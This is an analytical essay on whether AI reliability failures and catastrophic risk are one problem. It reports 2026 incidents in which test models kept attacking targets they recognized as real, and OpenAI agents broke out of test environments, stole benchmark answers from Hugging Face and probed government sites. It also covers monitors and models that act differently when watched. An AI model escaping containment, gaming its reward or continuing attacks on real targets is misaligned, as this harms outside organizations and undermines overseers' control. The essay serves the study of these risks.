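Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left access open. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, and Anthropic saw no evidence that any of them pursued a goal of its own. On this account, the incidents fit the reliability framing well because the test environment failed at its required function, which was to contain the models.

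The models' behavior complicates that account. In all four of its runs, the oldest model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack. The newest model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions about newer models from three incidents.

A faulty setup explains less of the OpenAI incident, because the models had no open path to the internet and had to break out. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that one lesson was that persistence is valuable "but can amplify misalignment", and it planned changes to both its security and its alignment training. The models were still pursuing the goal of the test, but they did so by stealing the answers. This was reward hacking, like the cleaning robot that games its score, but it had a victim outside the company.

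The incident was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people regained control without prohibitive effort or harm. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype. But the models had carried out a long plan against real targets despite obstacles, a capability that Bengio and colleagues consider relevant to loss of control. Their February judgment about what existing systems could do should therefore at least be reexamined.

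Preventing such incidents requires knowledge of both safety and security, because a company that tests powerful agents has to guard against the model as well as outsiders. Forlini (2026), in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who worried about a growing divide between the two fields. Safety researchers know how models deceive their evaluators, while security specialists know how attackers think but, in his view, know little about detecting a misaligned model.

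Laws that focus on deployment can miss these cases. Two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or the sabotage of a shutdown instruction, but only if they happened outside structured testing. The incident would therefore probably have been exempt. The draft predates both companies' disclosures, which may explain the gap.

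In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from tests. Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On December 6, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

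OpenAI's experience since July suggests how far a company can learn from such failures. It paused training after the Hugging Face incident and improved its test security. In September its agents got out of a secure environment again, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the earlier upgrades had not been enough. OpenAI paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, it also expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Waymo went through a similar cycle with construction zones, where its first fix was not enough either. Both companies could try again because the damage so far had been limited.

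## Arguments and evidence on whether the difference matters

People who agree that reliability failures differ from catastrophes can still disagree about what researchers should do. A funder with one grant to give, for example, has to decide whether work on dependable classifiers also helps against catastrophes. Some people think the two are the same problem at different stakes. Others think the fear of an AI takeover distracts from more urgent problems. Still others think reliability work does not reduce the gravest risks and may bring them closer.

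### One problem at different stakes

The first argument is that failures in different systems can share a cause. A classifier that detects blue sky instead of planes and an agent that runs to the coin's old location have both learned a rule that fits their training but not the intended task. The argument also assumes that methods that fix such faults in today's models will work on more capable ones. If so, a laboratory that makes image classifiers robust is also reducing catastrophic risk, using systems that are cheap and safe to experiment on. Open Philanthropy implied this reasoning when it funded Madry's robustness research through its program on the dangers of advanced AI.

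The assumption that methods will carry over needs the most support. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give one reason to believe it, though they consider such verbal arguments a poor guide. Future agents may choose their actions using a neural network that scores each option, for instance by predicting what people would value. An agent that searches for the highest score is in effect attacking that network, even if nobody involved is malicious. Suppose the network wildly overrates one harmful plan in 100,000. A person who compares ten plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding one. An agent that searches a million plans will find about ten, and it will probably choose one because the network overrates them. The network therefore needs good worst-case performance, which adversarial training tries to provide.

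Published research also gives the one-problem view some support. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers on AI safety. They sorted these by type of risk. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels and corrupted inputs. The smallest, on undesirable behavior, included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They concluded that AI safety is an extension of ordinary safety engineering, and worried that equating it with existential risk would exclude researchers who want safe AI but doubt predictions of extinction.

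The review's search method partly explains this result. "Robust" was one of the search terms, so the search was likely to find papers on noisy data. It ended on November 1, 2023, and left out most preprints and all online forums, where people discuss much of the work on catastrophic risk. The review is good evidence that "AI safety" has long included reliability, but a count of papers can't establish which risks are largest, or whether a method that handles wrong labels would help with an agent that has the wrong goal.

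A critic can reply that ordinary mistakes will become rarer as models improve, with or without robustness research. The remaining question would be what a capable system is trying to do, and studying image classifiers reveals little about that. Defenders can answer that worst-case failures, including jailbreaks, have persisted through years of progress.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety improves along with general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they computed the first principal component, PC₁, which is the set of weights on the benchmarks that best captures how the models differ. The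 capability score of model i is its weighted total:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one reverses the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. On every benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

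| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Handling sentences written to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
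| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company can raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

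Robustness benchmarks gave opposite results depending on the kind of test. Among 63 adversarially trained image models, ordinary accuracy had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on unusual but unaltered photographs and a −41.8% correlation with accuracy under a gradient attack. The negative correlation fits the trade-off that Madry's group had described. More capable language models likewise handled tricky sentences better but were no better at resisting jailbreaks. The one-problem argument is therefore weaker for ordinary mistakes and most convincing for the worst-case research in which Madry specialized, because general progress does not seem to solve that problem by itself.

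People who measure reliability can also mistake accuracy for something else. The Brier score, one of the measures that Rabanser's group at Princeton used for AI agents, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = E[(a − c)²] + E[a × (1 − a)]

Here c is the confidence a model reports, and a is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The first term measures calibration, while the second mostly reflects accuracy. Lower totals are better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 80% is poorly calibrated, yet it gets a better score of 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between language models' accuracy and their Brier scores, but only a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

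The correlations are rough because they are based on only 26 models. By the usual approximation, the 95% range for the jailbreak figure runs from about −63% to +8%, so there may be no relationship. Several models came from the same families, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since worked hard on resistance to jailbreaks. Even where safety improves with capability, reliability research may be worthwhile, because a hospital can't wait for the next generation of models to fix today's errors.

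### Takeover as a distraction

At the CSAIL workshop with Microsoft, Daniela Rus called the fear of takeover misdirected. According to MIT CSAIL, she asked instead who is accountable when a machine makes a decision and how people can ensure that it decides fairly.

MIT CSAIL reported her conclusion without her reasons. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a fuller version, which it calls the "distraction argument". According to this argument, talent, funding and attention are limited, and AI already harms people, especially in marginalized groups, while a catastrophe is improbable. Working to prevent a catastrophe therefore takes resources away from helping people who are being harmed now, and delays work on fairness until someone has dealt with a speculative risk.

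The claim that one concern takes resources from the other is the weak point, because the two can also help each other. A law that made developers responsible for what their models do could cover both a biased loan decision and a break-in at another company. An unlikely danger can still be important, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected cost as a hundred $1,000 failures. The events of 2026 have also weakened the claim that machines can't do much harm on their own initiative.

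Someone who agrees with Rus could reply that those events were failures of accountability, because companies ran dangerous tests behind inadequate barriers and outsiders suffered the consequences. Some resources, such as a legislature's time, are also limited. Roytburg and Miller complain that major international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and existential risk while largely neglecting bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics ignore catastrophic risk. These examples show that each side can neglect the other's concerns, but not that either concern takes money or researchers from the other.

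Some people who put catastrophe first call other work a distraction too. Ren and colleagues report the argument that developers needn't worry about malicious users, because any group that builds artificial general intelligence will lose control of it and everyone will die. This argument has the same weakness as the claim that worrying about AI takeover is a distraction, since a company can guard against criminals and loss of control at the same time.

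### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, share Rus's doubts about takeover, but they argue mainly about how fast technology changes society. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were "normal" in their sense, and object to treating it as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. They use "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

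In their account, a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes much. In a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan used the example of language models. Companies turn the models into products such as code editors, then some individuals start making simple apps with them, and wider habits adapt only later. He stressed the "big gap between models and products". If each stage takes years, people have time to find and fix failures, which reliability engineering depends on.

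In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens summarized the policies that follow from Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Governments should prioritize reducing uncertainty and prepare for catastrophic risk through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover. On this view, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore closest to the position that the problem is the same and only the stakes differ, because they take catastrophic risk seriously but want to manage it with methods that suit other technologies. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss new work, notes that their argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

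Oliviahelens thought Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labor market will change, but that the important question was whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. In *ai is not normal technology*, a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger added that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The blogger also accepted that their policy conclusions may be correct for a different reason, which is that defenders must keep up with attackers. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore agree on what to do next.

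Rapid progress in AI does not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that readers won over by the disappointing release of GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. The incidents of July 2026 are a stronger challenge to the thesis. The models harmed other organizations during testing, before anyone had turned them into a product, so slow adoption did not protect those organizations.

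### Reliability and faster deployment

People who put preventing catastrophe first criticize reliability work more harshly. They think the gravest harms will come from systems that work well, either for a criminal or in pursuit of the wrong goal, so making systems more reliable doesn't prevent those harms. Unreliability is also one reason companies don't give AI more responsibility. If engineers fix it, companies will deploy powerful systems sooner, possibly before anyone knows how to control them.

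Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who helped found the study of AI risk, takes the most extreme position. Roytburg and Miller summarize him as believing that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. If he is right, making current methods more reliable will not prevent that outcome, and making them more profitable may hasten it.

Some of Ren and colleagues' findings fit this criticism. The more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The team also reports the argument that robustness is a capability, because a lack of it had kept self-driving cars from spreading. Waymo's expansion since then fits that argument.

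Better reliability could increase the total number of failures if it leads people to use a system more. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a year and fails on 2% of them, or 20,000. Engineers halve the failure rate, and customers respond by using the agent three times as much. It now fails on 1% of three million tasks, or 30,000. Dangers the engineers did nothing about, such as misuse by criminals, could triple. Customers would also benefit from the extra tasks, so the change may still be worth making.

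One objection is that companies don't wait for their systems to be reliable before deploying them. They released language models that invent facts, and OpenAI went on training agents after one group had escaped. If companies deploy anyway, less research on reliability will only mean more accidents. Some of this research also directly helps prevent grave harm, because a model that resists jailbreaks is less useful to a criminal.

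A critic can accept this and become more selective. Ren and colleagues recommend "differential safety progress", meaning work that improves safety more than a model's other qualities. Defenses against jailbreaks would probably pass this test, while a method that mainly reduces ordinary errors would not. A funder could apply the test without first deciding how likely a takeover is. Estimates of how much reliability research speeds up deployment are still guesses, and Ren and colleagues' correlations don't measure this effect.

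### The distance between safety and ethics researchers

The disagreement also shows in who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, accountability and other effects on people. They then examined co-authorship because it is a stronger sign of collaboration than citation. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, compared with about 50% expected from random pairing.

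That figure covers only specialists, who used keywords from one field. Of the 4,564 authors, 51.0% had used keywords from both fields, and the published percentages are consistent only if they exclude collaborations with these mixed authors. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations within their field, and ethics authors had 68.2%. For every collaboration between the fields, there were therefore 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, so the share of collaborations within a field was (2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%. Including the mixed authors would make the two fields look less separate.

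Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the team assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of academic networks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers wrote about each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, all available by July 2025. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to rate how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. On both measures, 95.4% of the papers scored low. Only 59 papers discussed the other field in depth and combined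 ideas from both. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

None of those 59 papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, compared with about 20% of the papers rated low on both. The fields overlap most often in work on human values, for example when researchers train a model to follow moral rules and ask whose rules they should be.

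A low rating doesn't imply hostility to the other field. A paper on blurred images has no particular reason to discuss workplace discrimination, and a paper that cited the other field in passing still got a low rating for engagement. The ratings are also debatable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of them, their initial agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures are not fully independent of the model's judgment.

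Both studies compare safety research with ethics research and count robustness and catastrophic risk as parts of safety, so neither measures how much reliability research differs from research on catastrophic risk. By that classification, researchers on robustness and on catastrophic risk already share a field, while the Center's agenda includes both safety and ethics, as in its work on faulty data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers study how distribution shift reduces performance, while ethics researchers study how it affects fairness.

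Some evidence suggests that the fields are coming closer. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both have roots in technology ethics and safety engineering, and some scholars who work in both are trying to close the gap. Jailbreaks and data poisoning, once subjects for safety researchers, now appear at ethics conferences. In the few papers that engaged with or combined the fields, authors endorsed a risk or a remedy 70.89% of the time and rejected it only 1.36% of the time. But both studies end in 2025, so they can't show whether the incidents of 2026 brought people together. The OpenAI researcher whom Forlini quoted in September 2026, however, thought that safety and security specialists were drifting apart.

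### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, has combined the two framings more closely than most of the research. He led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current policy on severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an account of the essay by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

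Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI laboratories to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). As far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone who had practical experience keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

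Redundancy works because several safeguards must fail before anyone gets hurt. If three independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. Adding a 0.1% chance of a shared flaw that disables all three raises that rate to about one in a thousand. AI safeguards may well share flaws, for example if a company builds its monitors from the same model they monitor, or if a model recognizes when someone is testing it.

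A safeguard also has to lead to action. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson described a case in which OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and a person did not stop the training run until two and a half hours later. Aviation engineers would recognize this problem and could help fix it.

Robinson's proposal that AI companies borrow more from industries such as aviation and nuclear power belongs to the reliability framing. He also proposed that, before companies build much stronger systems, researchers develop the science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching. This second proposal is about misalignment, for which aviation has no ready solution, because an aircraft doesn't behave differently when an inspector is present. He thought that pressure for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

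His former position makes his account of OpenAI's habits valuable, but it is one person's view, and the company replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. He objected to relying on trial and error when the next failure may be too large to recover from. He did not reject learning from failure altogether, since aviation has learned a great deal from its accidents. People in both camps could accept that position, so the two sides are converging on engineering practice, though they still disagree about which dangers deserve the most money and attention.

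### One researcher's move

Madry went from directing the Center to assessing catastrophic risks at OpenAI. The move shows that one expert on robustness found the subject worth his time, and that a leading company thought him qualified for it. It is weaker evidence that the two jobs involved the same work with different stakes, since OpenAI may have hired him for his general ability or reputation, and he may have changed subjects because the new one mattered more to him.

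His later research is more informative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2025 paper he wrote with eight others, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, as an example of a method they found only in the safety literature, which is to watch a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. That fits the advice in his slides to monitor and audit models instead of certifying them. The habit of looking for the worst case carried over better than the technique, since monitoring a model's reasoning is quite different from training a classifier to withstand altered pixels.

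His career can also support the other side. OpenAI moved him to AI reasoning after about a year, which a critic could see as safety expertise being used to build more capable systems. When he returned to the company in October 2026, he attributed his change of priorities to the pace of AI progress and did not say that reliability and catastrophic risk had always been the same problem.
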